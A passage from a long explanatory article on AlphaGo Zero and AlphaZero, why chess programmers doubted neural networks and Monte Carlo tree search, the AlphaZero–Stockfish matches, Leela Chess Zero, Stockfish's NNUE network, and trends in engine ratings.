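AlphaGo Master's record suggests that DeepMind had made delusions much rarer by January 2017. If Master had still lost one game in five, its chance of winning 60 in a row would have been less than one in 600,000. But 60 straight wins are compatible with a loss rate of up to about 5 per cent, and the games took place online, where opponents may have had less opportunity to look for weaknesses. Researchers later found positions that Go programs stronger than Master misjudged.

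### Even odds for self-play alone

Silver said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he thought of the algorithm for learning from self-play alone on his honeymoon, before the Lee match. The team was then too busy preparing for Lee to try it. He said human games had been a practical shortcut from the start, because they let the team study what neural networks could learn separately from whether trial and error would work.

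When DeepMind returned to the idea of training a program without human games, Silver was unsure whether it could become as strong as AlphaGo. "It was 50, 50, I think," he said. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee.

Silver had doubted whether self-play would match the earlier program, but after three days of training AlphaGo Zero won every game against it. An even forecast allowed for either result, but a win this large was harder to reconcile with his doubts.

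Silver was uncertain partly by choice. He said that he saw little value in an experiment that he was 95 per cent confident would succeed, and preferred questions with unknown answers. If a researcher consistently picks experiments with even odds, about half of them should fail. Outsiders mostly hear about the successes, so they may overestimate how predictable those were.

Silver's explanation of why self-play worked starts with AlphaGo's delusions, the positions it misjudged. These errors came from the human games, the search and the learning algorithm, and he believed that a complex system could only remove them by correcting itself. When a program evaluates its position as winning and then loses, it can use the result to correct its evaluation. Silver thought that more rounds of this would remove the delusions, and that the same process should then work from any starting point, including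 random play.

The interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether correcting one error might create others. Silver agreed that it does, but pointed out that in a two-player game of this kind, repeated self-improvement is certain to lead to perfect play if the program can store a separate entry for every position. Go has about 10^170 positions, too many for any program to store. A neural network uses the same weights for all positions, so correcting its judgement of one can change its judgement of another. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to AlphaGo Zero, and Silver's even odds were reasonable.

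He then predicted that if someone ran AlphaZero with much more computing power than DeepMind had used, the new program would beat the old one 100–0. A still larger run a few years later would beat that program 100–0, and he expected this pattern to continue for at least his lifetime.

Silver's prediction is bold, because a program must win 99.3 per cent of its games, which means a lead of about 860 Elo points, to have even a 50 per cent chance of winning 100 in a row. AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over AlphaGo Master corresponds to only about 360 points, although Silver was predicting the effect of much larger increases in computing power. The prediction must fail at some point, because between two perfect players the same colour wins every time, and a match in which they alternate colours ends 50–50. Silver accepted that there is a limit to how well Go can be played but argued that no physical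 computer could reach it, since Go has far more positions than the universe has atoms. The number of positions makes it impossible to store them all, but a program might play almost perfectly without doing so.

### Shogi on the first run

Silver said that the purpose of removing human knowledge from AlphaGo had always been to make the method work in other games. DeepMind applied AlphaZero to chess and then to shogi, where captured pieces can return to the board. Silver said that the shogi program in the AlphaZero paper came from the first time the team ran the system on that game, and that it "just worked out of the box."

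If his account is right, the program succeeded at shogi on the first attempt, so the team could not have picked the best of several shogi attempts. That makes the result better evidence for the method than a win after many attempts. A team that tries 20 configurations and publishes the best one may have found settings that suit one game.

AlphaZero needed no trial and error to find its settings for shogi, but the team had already done that work in Go. Silver and colleagues write that they chose AlphaGo Zero's search settings using a network from a preliminary run, then tuned them again for the 40-day run.

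Silver gave no odds for shogi comparable to his 50–50 for Go, so it is impossible to say how far the shogi result exceeded his expectations.

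## Why chess programmers doubted neural networks

By 2017, researchers had been putting neural networks into chess programs for more than twenty years without coming near the strength of the best engines, and programmers had a convincing explanation. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver argued in *KnightCap* in 1999 that chess tactics are hard to judge without looking many moves ahead, and that each extra move of depth multiplies the number of positions to score. A program therefore has to score each position quickly, which they saw as "ruling out the use of expensive evaluation functions such as neural networks".

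By Hsu's figures for chess, each extra ply requires searching about six times as many positions and adds 200 to 300 rating points. A program that scores positions a thousand times more slowly would therefore search nearly four plies less deeply and lose roughly 800 to 1,150 points. A player rated 800 points below its opponent scores about one point in a hundred games. A neural network that slow would have to judge positions well enough to make up that loss.

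### How Stockfish worked in 2016

Stockfish, an open-source program, won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. Like Deep Blue, it combined a fast search with a handcrafted evaluation function.

*Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a master's thesis at Imperial College London, divided Stockfish's evaluation function into nine parts. One part counted material, with extra credit for combinations such as a pair of bishops, and another gave each piece a bonus or penalty for the square it stood on. Others scored pawn structure, king safety, threats to undefended pieces, safe space on a player's own side, and features of particular pieces, such as a rook on a file without pawns. The mobility part counted the squares a piece could move to, excluding those controlled by a less valuable enemy piece. The last part moved the score towards zero when the remaining pieces often lead to a draw.

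Adding up weighted features takes very little time. But a feature counts for the same amount whatever else is on the board, unless a programmer thinks of the exception and adds it as another feature.

Stockfish also needed quiescence search, an extra search through captures and checks. Without it, a search that stopped just after a queen took a pawn would score the program as a pawn ahead, even if another pawn was about to take the queen. Searching one ply deeper would leave the same problem at the new stopping point.

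Much of Stockfish's strength came from deciding what not to search. Futility pruning skipped moves that would not be useful even with the largest plausible change in the score. Late move reductions searched moves near the end of the list less deeply, on the assumption that the best moves came first. Stockfish searched checks and moves without a sensible alternative more deeply. It used the results of a shallow search to order the moves for a deeper one. It also stored positions so that it could reuse its work when a different sequence of moves led to the same position. Silver and colleagues measured its speed at 70 million positions per second on 64 processor threads.

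### NeuroChess and KnightCap

An early test of a neural evaluation function seemed to confirm the doubts. *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* (Thrun, 1995) described NeuroChess, whose network scored positions from 175 handcrafted features. Thrun trained it by temporal-difference learning, in which the target for each position was the network's own score two plies later, and the target for the last position was the result of the game. A second network, trained on 120,000 expert games to predict the position two plies ahead, helped identify which features mattered.

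Thrun tested NeuroChess against GNU-Chess, a free program, and gave both the same search routine. When both searched two plies deep, NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games, or 13 per cent. When GNU-Chess searched four plies deep and NeuroChess two, NeuroChess won only 11 games. The first result suggests that the network judged positions worse than a handcrafted function, and the second shows how much the two extra plies helped GNU-Chess.

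NeuroChess also learned false patterns from its training games. In one game it moved its queen to the centre within three moves, which is usually a mistake because the opponent can attack the queen. Grandmasters put their queens there only when it is safe, so in their games a central queen is correlated with winning. Thrun found that more self-play removed the error but made training much slower. Evaluating a large network took about a hundred times as long as evaluating an optimised linear function. He hoped that specialised neural-network chips would solve this.

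Silver and colleagues describe KnightCap's evaluation function as a neural network, but Baxter and colleagues, who developed it, describe it as linear, like Stockfish's. KnightCap is therefore evidence about slow evaluation functions and self-play, but not about neural networks. Baxter and colleagues adapted temporal-difference learning to deep search by adjusting the score of the position at the end of the best line found, instead of the position on the board.

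KnightCap began with sensible piece values and zero for every other weight, and played people and programs on an internet chess server. Its rating there rose from 1,650 to 2,150, the level of a human master, in three days and 308 games. A later version with 5,872 features easily beat Crafty, a strong free program, when Crafty was limited to KnightCap's search depth. But KnightCap was about ten times slower than Crafty, and "faster programs searching more deeply" routinely crushed it.

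Baxter and colleagues also tried self-play. After 600 games against itself, KnightCap scored only 11 per cent against the version that had learned online, a gap of about 360 rating points. They explained that a program without randomness plays many nearly identical games against itself and doesn't meet the positions strong opponents would force on it. Good starting piece values also mattered. When every weight started at the value of a pawn, KnightCap's rating reached only about 1,550 after more than 1,000 online games.

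These results contributed to a general distrust of self-play in chess. A 2008 paper on FUSc#, a chess program from the Free University of Berlin, reported that learning by playing against oneself "does not yield satisfying results". Buchner (2025), who quotes the paper in *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy*, calls this the common sense of the time. But in 2009 David Silver and others published Meep, which learned its weights by self-play, starting from random values, and beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. Meep still depended on handcrafted features.

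Programmers had fewer doubts about automatically tuning the weights of those features. Tomoyuki Kaneko and Kunihito Hoki trained a shogi evaluation function with a million features to choose the moves that experts had played. According to Silver and colleagues, Bonanza, which won the 2013 World Computer Shogi Championship, used a related large-scale optimization. So the question in chess was whether a network could replace the handcrafted features and still run fast enough.

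### Giraffe and DeepChess

Lai's own program, Giraffe, came closer than NeuroChess to replacing handcrafted features. Its network received 363 simple inputs, such as the coordinates of each piece, how far it could move in each direction, and the least valuable piece attacking or defending each square. Lai started the network with basic piece values, then had Giraffe play against itself for 12 moves at a time. He drew the starting positions from 5 million positions in computer games and made one random move in each, so that Giraffe would also learn about unbalanced positions. Training took about 72 hours on a machine with 20 processor cores.

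Lai measured progress with the Strategic Test Suite, 1,500 positions that test ideas such as the control of open files. Giraffe's score rose from about 6,000 to about 9,500 out of 15,000. Lai judged this comparable to the best engines' scores when Giraffe had time to search as many positions as they did. The suite contains no deep tactics, so it tests only the part of chess where networks looked most promising. Lai thought it might still underrate Giraffe, because other programmers could have tuned their engines to a well-known test.

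In actual games, Giraffe played at about the level of an International Master, which Lai put at 2,400. He put the best engines above 3,200. Ratings for people and programs are only loosely comparable, but speed alone can't explain an 800-point gap. Giraffe was less than ten times slower than the best engines, which by Hsu's figures would lower its rating by no more than about 390 points. Lai had also left out many of the aggressive shortcuts that other engines used, because he wanted Giraffe to learn what to search.

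For that purpose Lai trained a second network to predict the best move, which was among its first three choices 70 per cent of the time. The network added about 48 Elo points if its running time was ignored, but it was so slow that he used it only where the search had more than about 100 positions to examine below a move. With running time included, the gain was about 20 points.

*DeepChess* (David, Netanyahu and Wolf, 2017), which first appeared at a conference in 2016, went further and used no chess features. Its network received only the pieces on each square, the side to move and the castling rights. The team trained it on positions from about 386,000 games between computer programs, excluding draws. Each training pair contained one position from a game that White won and one from a game that Black won, and the network had to identify which was which. It was right 98 per cent of the time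 on new positions. The team then trained a much smaller network to imitate it, which lost about one percentage point of accuracy, and put the small network into the search of Falcon, an established chess program.

The new program, DeepChess, ran four times slower than Falcon with its original evaluation function, but beat it 51.5–48.5 over 100 games. With four times as much thinking time, DeepChess won 63.5–36.5, equivalent to 96 Elo points. It also beat Crafty 59–41. These results suggest that the network judged positions better than Falcon's function, which had more than 100 parameters and which programmers had tuned for nearly ten years. But a score over 100 games has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so only the result with extra time is clearly better than even. David and colleagues did not test DeepChess against Stockfish.

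| Program | Evaluation function | Learned from | Speed | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroChess, 1995 | Network with 175 handcrafted features | Expert games and self-play | Evaluation about 100 times slower than a linear one | Won 13% against GNU-Chess at equal depth |
| KnightCap, 1999 | Linear, later with 5,872 features | Online games | About 10 times slower than Crafty | Human master |
| Giraffe, 2015 | Network with 363 simple inputs | Self-play | Less than 10 times slower than the best engines | About International Master |
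| DeepChess, 2016 | Network with piece positions only | Results of computer games | 4 times slower than Falcon | Level with Falcon |

### What people wrote on chess programming forums

In a February 1997 discussion on a computer chess newsgroup, *Neural Nets in Chess*, Barrett (1997) asked why nobody trained a network on every position from grandmaster games. Jay Scott, who ran a website on machine learning in games, replied that people had tried learning from such games and from self-play, and that "neither one has worked well in chess, so far". Tom Kerrigan pointed out that the search is supposed to handle tactics and the evaluation function quiet positions. He had no idea how to train a network without tactics influencing what it learned.

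Simon Read wrote that a network would take much longer than a handcrafted function to evaluate a position, but that the extra time might be acceptable if its evaluations were good enough. Barrett thought a network might drastically reduce the number of positions a program had to examine, which is close to how AlphaZero later played. Another participant, Graham Douglass, was sure that someone would build such a program and wondered only who would be first. Barrett was less accurate about existing methods. He doubted that the next version of Deep Blue would beat Kasparov, which it did three months later.

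Members of TalkChess, a forum for chess programmers, were still divided after AlphaGo. In a thread about the program DeepChess, one was enthusiastic ("First the go, now the chess"). Another said that researchers had turned to networks in Go because handcrafted evaluation functions are so hard to write for that game, and expected neural evaluation in chess to take "quite a while". A third objected that the claim of a 60-point lead over Crafty rested on only 100 games, but still found the result impressive.

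Another forum thread, *Deep Pink*, discussed an engine with a neural evaluation function. One member concluded that networks give up speed for accuracy and are at a disadvantage against engines built for speed. Another reported that Deep Pink had scored only 30 to 35 per cent against Sunfish, a simple and weak program, and called Giraffe the strongest engine with neural evaluation. That member had joined in January 2017, so Giraffe was apparently still the strongest such engine in the year AlphaZero appeared.

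Rasmus Althoff, posting on the forum as Ras in *Neuronet plus conventional approach combined*, gave a more basic reason for doubt. He argued that networks respond to small changes in their input with small changes in their output, whereas moving one chess piece by one square can decide the game. Thrun had raised the same difficulty in 1995. Lai replied that Giraffe used a conventional search, and that he had considered adding a fast search to work out the tactics.

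### Why MCTS looked wrong for chess

Even people who believed in neural networks doubted that Monte Carlo tree search would work in chess. David and colleagues knew about AlphaGo when they wrote that Monte Carlo search "is not applicable to chess". They considered chess much more tactical than Go, and argued that a single good reply is enough to make a move bad, even if the move turns out well against every other reply.

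For example, suppose the opponent has 35 replies to a move, of which 34 are good for the program and one wins the program's queen. An average over all the replies makes the move look excellent, whereas minimax scores it by the opponent's best reply. MCTS corrects the average over time by visiting the strong reply more often, but it first has to discover that the reply is strong. If the opponent needs to find three exact moves in a row, with 35 choices each time, a random playout will find them about once in 43,000 attempts. Game researchers call this kind of position a shallow trap. An alpha-beta program finds it by searching five plies ahead. There are about 52 million five-ply sequences, and at 70 million positions per second Stockfish could check them all in under a second, even without pruning.

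Consistent with this reasoning, chess programs that used traditional MCTS were much weaker than alpha-beta programs. Silver and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Raghuram Ramanujan and others and a 2012 master's thesis by Oleg Arenz for this finding.

### What the earlier programs had tested

Programmers' doubts about neural networks combined separate claims, some better supported than others. NeuroChess supported the claim that networks judge chess positions poorly, but by 2016 this was the weakest of these claims. Giraffe had done well on positional tests, and DeepChess had clearly beaten Falcon when it had enough time to make up for its slower evaluation.

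The evidence that networks were too slow was better, though it applied to small networks on ordinary processors. DeepChess gained about 86 points from four times as much thinking time, or 43 points per doubling. At that rate, a program running a thousand times slower would lose about 430 points, which is a large loss but far smaller than Hsu's figures imply. The estimate is rough, because it extends a noisy result from two doublings to ten. Lai and David's team had both tried to make evaluation faster, so their programs did not test whether a much larger network could make up for a much greater loss of speed. AlphaZero ran on the kind of specialised chips that Thrun had hoped for, but Stockfish still searched nearly 900 times as many positions per second.

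The evidence against MCTS came from programs without strong networks. All the learning programs in the table used alpha-beta search, so none of them tested MCTS with a network to suggest moves and judge positions. Baxter and colleagues anticipated part of this combination in 1999, when they wrote that "learning to search selectively" offered far greater improvement than a better evaluation function. Lai took up the idea in Giraffe, then joined DeepMind and co-wrote the AlphaZero paper.

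In that paper, Silver and colleagues suggest that MCTS may suit networks better than alpha-beta search does. A network sometimes misjudges a position badly. Alpha-beta search can pass the largest error up to the move being considered, while MCTS averages the scores, which lets errors cancel. Suppose that 100 positions are equally good and the network's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The error of the average is about 0.01, but the highest of the 100 scores is typically about 0.25 too high. Averaging helps less in practice because a network tends to misjudge similar positions in the same way. The explanation came after the result, and it doesn't rule out alpha-beta search with a network, which later versions of Stockfish use successfully.

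## AlphaZero's matches with Stockfish and Elmo, and chess engines since

AlphaZero won 28 of its 100 games against Stockfish in December 2017, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64 per cent corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. It won 25 games with White and only 3 with Black. In shogi, AlphaZero won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo, the 2017 world computer champion, which corresponds to a lead of about 400 Elo points.

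Every program had one minute per move. Stockfish and Elmo each ran 64 threads on ordinary processors and had a 1 GB hash table, which stores positions already searched. AlphaZero used one machine with four TPUs. Silver and colleagues measured its speed at 80,000 positions per second in chess and 40,000 in shogi, compared with 70 million for Stockfish and 35 million for Elmo.

Those 100 chess games began from the normal starting position. DeepMind also ran a 100-game match from each of the twelve openings most popular with human players. Over these 1,200 games AlphaZero won 290, drew 886 and lost 24, scoring 61 per cent of the points, equivalent to a lead of about 78 Elo points. Stockfish could therefore beat AlphaZero occasionally, even under the 2017 conditions.

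The team also varied the thinking time, starting from 40 milliseconds per move. AlphaZero gained more rating points from extra time than Stockfish or Elmo did. Programmers had expected MCTS to fall into short tactical traps in chess. If AlphaZero had kept falling into them, it should have lost ground as Stockfish searched deeper.

Chess players reacted with awe and suspicion. In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers collected the first reactions of eight grandmasters at a tournament in London. Wesley So wondered whether AlphaZero's rating might be 3,700 or close to 4,000, although a 100-point lead over an engine rated about 3,400 implies only 3,500. Levon Aronian was excited but "not sure about the conditions".

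### Objections to the 2017 match

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, sent Doggers a statement that called the result "not particularly meaningful" because of the time control and Stockfish's settings. Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical positions and spend extra time on them, but it could not spend extra time when it had exactly one minute for every move.

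Romstad also objected that the hash table was far too small for the number of threads, and that nobody had tested Stockfish much with so many threads. Stockfish searched 4.2 billion positions per move, and the 1 GB table had room for about a quarter of a byte per position, so it must have discarded most of what it found. The loss matters more with many threads because Stockfish's threads share their results through the hash table. One Stockfish contributor thought 16 GB would have been reasonable.

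AlphaZero played Stockfish 8, which was then a year old. Stockfish contributors rated the newest version more than 40 points higher in fast games. Stockfish also played without an opening book, a stored collection of good first moves, though AlphaZero had no book either.

The objection about hardware was the hardest to assess. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the grandmasters in London, said AlphaZero was "basically using the Google super computer" while Stockfish ran on the equivalent of his laptop. This confuses training with play, since DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the training games but AlphaZero played the match on four. Even so, nobody could buy a TPU, and Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans".

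The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reported a complaint from Jose Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master, that DeepMind had published ten games against Stockfish, all won by AlphaZero, but none of its losses to Elmo. He wanted examples of the program's weaknesses, as is customary in scientific papers. DeepMind told The Register that it could not comment while the paper was under peer review.

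The critics disagreed about what a fairer match would show. Romstad expected a much higher percentage of draws. In a forum discussion, *AlphaZero beats AlphaGo Zero, Stockfish, and Elmo*, one member thought Stockfish would have come much closer but probably still lost if it had used a good opening book, proper time management and the latest version. Another put AlphaZero's true level at 2,850 and attributed the rest of its apparent strength to a 30-to-1 hardware advantage.

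### The 1,000-game match of 2018

A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the peer-reviewed results in *Science* as *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. They replaced the 100-game chess match with one of 1,000 games and changed most of the conditions that critics had attacked. According to Chess Programming Wiki, Stockfish now had the settings from its 2016 victory in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) reported that Stockfish also had 32 GB of hash memory and access to endgame tablebases, which store perfect play for positions with few pieces.

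| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero v. Stockfish | 80,000 v. 70 million | 60,000 v. 60 million |
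| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's lead in Elo points | 100 | 52 |

AlphaZero won again, but its lead fell by about half. The share of draws rose from 72 to 84 per cent, as Romstad had predicted. The forum member who expected Stockfish to lose by a smaller margin was also right. AlphaZero's rating could not have been 2,850, because a player rated 550 points below Stockfish would score about 4 per cent against it, and AlphaZero scored 57 per cent.

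The smaller lead suggests that the 2017 settings hurt Stockfish. In a 60-move game, three hours plus the increments allow about 195 seconds per move, more than three times as much as before. By DeepMind's measurements, extra time should have helped AlphaZero more than Stockfish. But longer games between strong engines also produce more draws, which pull any score towards 50 per cent, so the settings may not explain the whole change.

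Silver and colleagues tested the other objections separately. AlphaZero also beat the development version of Stockfish from 13 January 2018 and a variant with a strong opening book. The book helped Stockfish, which won a substantial number of games with White. Part of that gain arose because the team had AlphaZero choose its opening moves partly at random, to avoid repeating the same game, and this lost it some games.

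In the test most relevant to the hardware objection, AlphaZero had 18 minutes per game plus 1.5 seconds per move, a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and still won. If time and hardware are interchangeable, that equals less than half of one TPU for the full time. Silver and colleagues likened the speed of a first-generation TPU to that of a Titan V, a graphics card anyone could buy. ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* described that card as nearly identical in performance to one costing $1,200. So AlphaZero did not need a supercomputer to beat Stockfish 8, although its training had used thousands of TPUs.

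In shogi, the new conditions made almost no difference. AlphaZero won 91.2 per cent of its games against Elmo, compared with 90 per cent in 2017. It won 98.2 per cent of the games in which it moved first. With only a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time, it still won 46 per cent.

DeepMind also released more evidence. Its post about the results, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), let readers download 210 of the chess games and 100 of the shogi games. The Science paper came with pseudocode for the algorithm. The chess news website chess24 called the new matches "much more rigorous".

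The 2018 results showed that bad settings had not caused Stockfish 8's defeat. But DeepMind ran both sides of every match and did not release AlphaZero. The newest version of Stockfish it tested was almost eleven months old when the paper appeared, and Stockfish was improving quickly. Only a public competition between programs maintained by their own developers could show whether AlphaZero's method would stay ahead.

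### Leela Chess Zero in open competition

Romstad had suggested in his statement that volunteers might pool their computers to train a program like AlphaZero. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that did this, made its first release on 9 January 2018. Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, led the work and adapted the code from Leela Zero, a Go program modelled on AlphaGo Zero.

TCEC offered the best public test of the new program. Its organisers run all the games on their own hardware, broadcast them live, and choose the opening positions, many of which favour one side. Engines compete in divisions, and the best two meet in a 100-game superfinal.

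Leela started Season 14, in November 2018, in the third division. It won promotion to the superfinal and lost to Stockfish by one point. The next season, it became the first engine with a neural network to win the championship. The table lists the superfinals from the period when the lead changed.

| Season | Dates | Winner | Runner-up | Score | Winner's wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
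| 14 | November 2018 – February 2019 | Stockfish | Leela | 50.5–49.5 | 10, 81, 9 |
| 15 | March – May 2019 | Leela | Stockfish | 53.5–46.5 | 14, 79, 7 |
| 16 | July – October 2019 | Stockfish | AllieStein | 54.5–45.5 | 14, 81, 5 |
| 17 | January – April 2020 | Leela | Stockfish | 52.5–47.5 | 17, 71, 12 |
| 18 | May – July 2020 | Stockfish | Leela | 53.5–46.5 | 23, 61, 16 |

AllieStein, another neural-network engine that followed AlphaZero's approach, reached the superfinal when Leela did not. In Season 16, half of the engines in the top division used neural networks.

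None of these matches alone settles which engine was stronger. Leela won Season 15 with 53.5 per cent of the points and 79 draws. If the games were independent, the standard error was about 2.3 percentage points, so Leela's score was only about one and a half standard errors above even. Over their four superfinals, Leela scored 202 points and Stockfish 198, so the two were practically equal for about 18 months.

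Season 17 came closest to repeating the conditions of DeepMind's 2018 match. The organisers gave neural-network engines four of the $1,200 cards that ChessBase had compared to a TPU, and doubled the conventional engines' cores from 44 to 88. Leela won by five points. Stockfish had improved for more than three years since version 8, so Leela's win shows that an independent team could achieve a result like DeepMind's against a much stronger opponent.

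The forum member who expected Stockfish to lose a fair match in 2017 had also guessed that, if Google didn't release AlphaZero, a revolution in computer chess "may be delayed a couple years or so". Leela won its first championship 17 months later.

### NNUE, a neural network for ordinary processors

Stockfish's later lead came from a neural network of its own. Yu Nasu proposed the design, called NNUE, in 2018 for computer shogi engines that use alpha-beta search. The name stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", with the initials in reverse. Nasu wanted a network fast enough to evaluate millions of positions per second on an ordinary processor.

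One move changes very little on the board, so NNUE can keep most of its previous calculation and correct it for the new position. AlphaZero's deep network recomputes practically everything each time.

The first network that Stockfish adopted describes a position by where each piece stands relative to a king. It has one input for every combination of the king's square (64 options), the kind of other piece (ten, five of each colour) and that piece's square (64), which makes 40,960 inputs. The network uses this description twice, once for each king. At most 30 inputs are switched on in each description, because a full board has 30 pieces besides the kings.

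Each input has its own list of 256 learned numbers. To evaluate a position from scratch, the program adds up the lists of all the inputs that are on, which takes up to 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions for each king. After a knight move, it subtracts the list for the knight's old square and adds the list for the new one, which takes 512 operations per king. For a capture, it subtracts one more list. The program recomputes a king's total from scratch only when that king moves, because all the inputs in its description change.

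The two totals together contain 512 numbers, which pass through two layers of 32 units each to produce one score. This last part takes about 17,000 multiplications for every position the program scores. It uses small whole numbers, and modern processors can multiply dozens of these at once.

Most of what the network has learned is in the first layer, which has more than 10 million weights. Stockfish 8 gave a rook on an open file a fixed bonus, but NNUE can learn a different value for a rook on each square for each king position. The later layers can combine these values in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

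The first networks learned largely to predict the scores that Stockfish had found by searching several moves ahead. A network that does this well helps the search, because a single evaluation already reflects some of what a deeper search would find.

Stockfish's developers added NNUE in August 2020 and released it in Stockfish 12 on 2 September. They tested Stockfish 12 against Stockfish 11 in pairs of games, with each engine playing both sides of the same opening, and it won about ten times as many pairs as it lost. That ratio leaves out tied pairs, so it doesn't directly give a rating difference. If every decided pair ended 1.5–0.5, the gain would be about 70 Elo points with half of the pairs tied and about 120 with a fifth tied. Either gain would be at least as large as AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish 8 in the 2018 match.

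Stockfish 12 still used the handcrafted evaluation for some positions. In July 2023, the developers removed it, so Stockfish now scores every position with a neural network.

### The strongest engines in 2026

Stockfish has won every TCEC superfinal since Season 18, twelve in a row. It won the first with a version from June 2020, so it had regained the lead before it adopted its neural network, NNUE. NNUE then sustained that lead, and in the next three superfinals, all against Leela, Stockfish scored 54.5, 53 and 56 points out of 100, an average lead of about 31 Elo points. The two engines had been nearly equal from 2018 to 2020.

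Leela remained the runner-up in every superfinal from Season 23 to Season 28, losing the last, in 2025, by 57.5–42.5. In 2024 it also won two other TCEC tournaments played under the Swiss system, in which each engine meets a range of opponents instead of one. Leela did not reach the superfinal of Season 29, which ended in April 2026. Stockfish won it 59–41 against an engine called Reckless, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses.

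Stockfish 19 appeared in September 2026. The CCRL rating list, which ranks engines by their results in many test games, put Stockfish at about 3,650 in 2026, first among engines that run on ordinary processors.

Romstad's other predictions were less accurate than his guess about volunteers. He thought that a program like AlphaZero might run on ordinary computers within a few years. Neural networks began running on them in 2020, but inside alpha-beta engines. He also feared that the high cost of training would end the days of "hundreds of unique chess engines", but TCEC still fills several leagues, and newcomers still reach its finals.

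### How the programmers' doubts held up

Before 2017, many programmers believed that neural networks were too slow and judged chess positions badly, and that MCTS did not suit a tactical game. Plaat remembers that researchers widely held the same view of networks for games in general, and that many master's theses by "stubborn students" had confirmed it.

The doubt about judgement was wrong. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching a thousandth as many positions, so it must have got far more out of each one. Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, one of the grandmasters in London, noticed that Stockfish often evaluated its position as fine for about 20 moves before things went wrong. Matthew Sadler, who analysed thousands of AlphaZero's games, told Silver and colleagues that traditional engines can drift in positions without a concrete solution to calculate. Stockfish's developers reached the same conclusion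 when they deleted the evaluation function that programmers had refined for more than a decade.

The doubt about speed was better founded. Hsu's figures for chess imply that a thousandfold loss of speed should lower a program's rating by 800 to 1,150 points, and the DeepChess results imply a loss of about 430. AlphaZero was still 52 points ahead, so by these estimates its network and search made up about 480 to 1,200 points. The estimates come from alpha-beta programs and fit MCTS only loosely. Speed still matters, and the strongest engine of 2026 is again a fast searcher on ordinary processors. Programmers were wrong to assume that a neural network had to be slow. Baxter and colleagues had ruled out networks for that reason in 1999, but NNUE made them fast enough to use.

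AlphaZero and Leela disproved the claim that MCTS could not work in chess. A version of the conventional engine Komodo that used MCTS also climbed from the fourth division of TCEC to the top one in Season 14. But MCTS is not clearly the better search for engines that use a neural network. Since 2020, Stockfish has combined a network with alpha-beta search and beaten Leela in every superfinal they have played. The two engines also use different networks and hardware, so these results don't isolate the effect of the search.

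Rasmus Althoff's concern that networks respond too smoothly for chess was reasonable for networks alone, but all the successful engines combine a network with a search that works out the tactics.

### AlphaZero and the rise of chess ratings

Ratings of the best chess programs had risen steadily for decades. *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, put the growth at about 50 Elo points per year. It estimated Stockfish's rating at around 3,400 and AlphaZero's at perhaps around 3,500, which would put AlphaZero two years ahead of the trend.

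AI Impacts' method of measuring jumps gives an even smaller figure, because it subtracts the time since the previous record. Stockfish 8 was about a year old in December 2017. AlphaZero's 100-point lead in the first match put it 100/50 − 1 = 1 year ahead, and its 52-point lead in the fairer match put it almost exactly on trend. Both results are far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Stockfish had once gained 120 points in twelve months, after its developers began testing every change on volunteers' computers in 2013.

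Draws narrow the gaps between chess ratings, so AlphaZero led by only 52 points despite winning 155 games and losing 6. The trend was measured on the same scale, though, and draws also limited the gains in its later years.

Shogi has fewer draws, and AlphaZero's lead there was much larger. If the best shogi programs had also been gaining 50 points per year, a lead of 400 points over the reigning champion would have equaled seven or eight years of progress. But that rate comes from chess, and shogi programs may have been improving faster, since they had only recently overtaken the best human players.

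AlphaZero broke from the past more clearly in its method than in its rating. Earlier engines had improved through decades of work on handcrafted features and search shortcuts. AlphaZero used none of these and passed Stockfish after a few hours of training. Christiano had asked Yudkowsky to predict whether the arrival of neural evaluation would stand out on a graph of chess engine ratings. AlphaZero's rating hardly stands out, and Stockfish's gain from adding neural evaluation (NNUE) in 2020 equaled one and a half to two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

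Princeton CITP also predicted that the rise in ratings would soon stop. It argued that an engine that makes a mistake in only half of its games should at least draw the others against a perfect player. That would give it 25 per cent of the points and place it no more than about 200 points below perfection. Ken Regan's research on how often engines make mistakes suggested that perfect play corresponds to a rating of around 3,600. At 50 points per year, ratings would level off within a couple of years. One reader, an International Master in correspondence chess, replied that AlphaZero's results and new style of play seemed to refute the idea that engines were close to perfect.

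Rating growth has slowed, but it did not stop on that schedule. Ratings rose from 3,400 in January 2018 to 3,650 in 2026, or roughly 30 points per year, if the two figures are comparable. That is uncertain because each rating list sets its own starting point. The TCEC results don't depend on a rating list, and 64 of the 100 games in the 2026 superfinal were decisive, so the best engines can still beat each other, at least from the unbalanced openings that the organisers choose.

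## Training curves of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

A training curve plots a program's playing strength against its training time. DeepMind published curves for AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and for AlphaZero that December. Most readers learned only how many hours each program needed to overtake a famous opponent.

### AlphaGo Zero's first run

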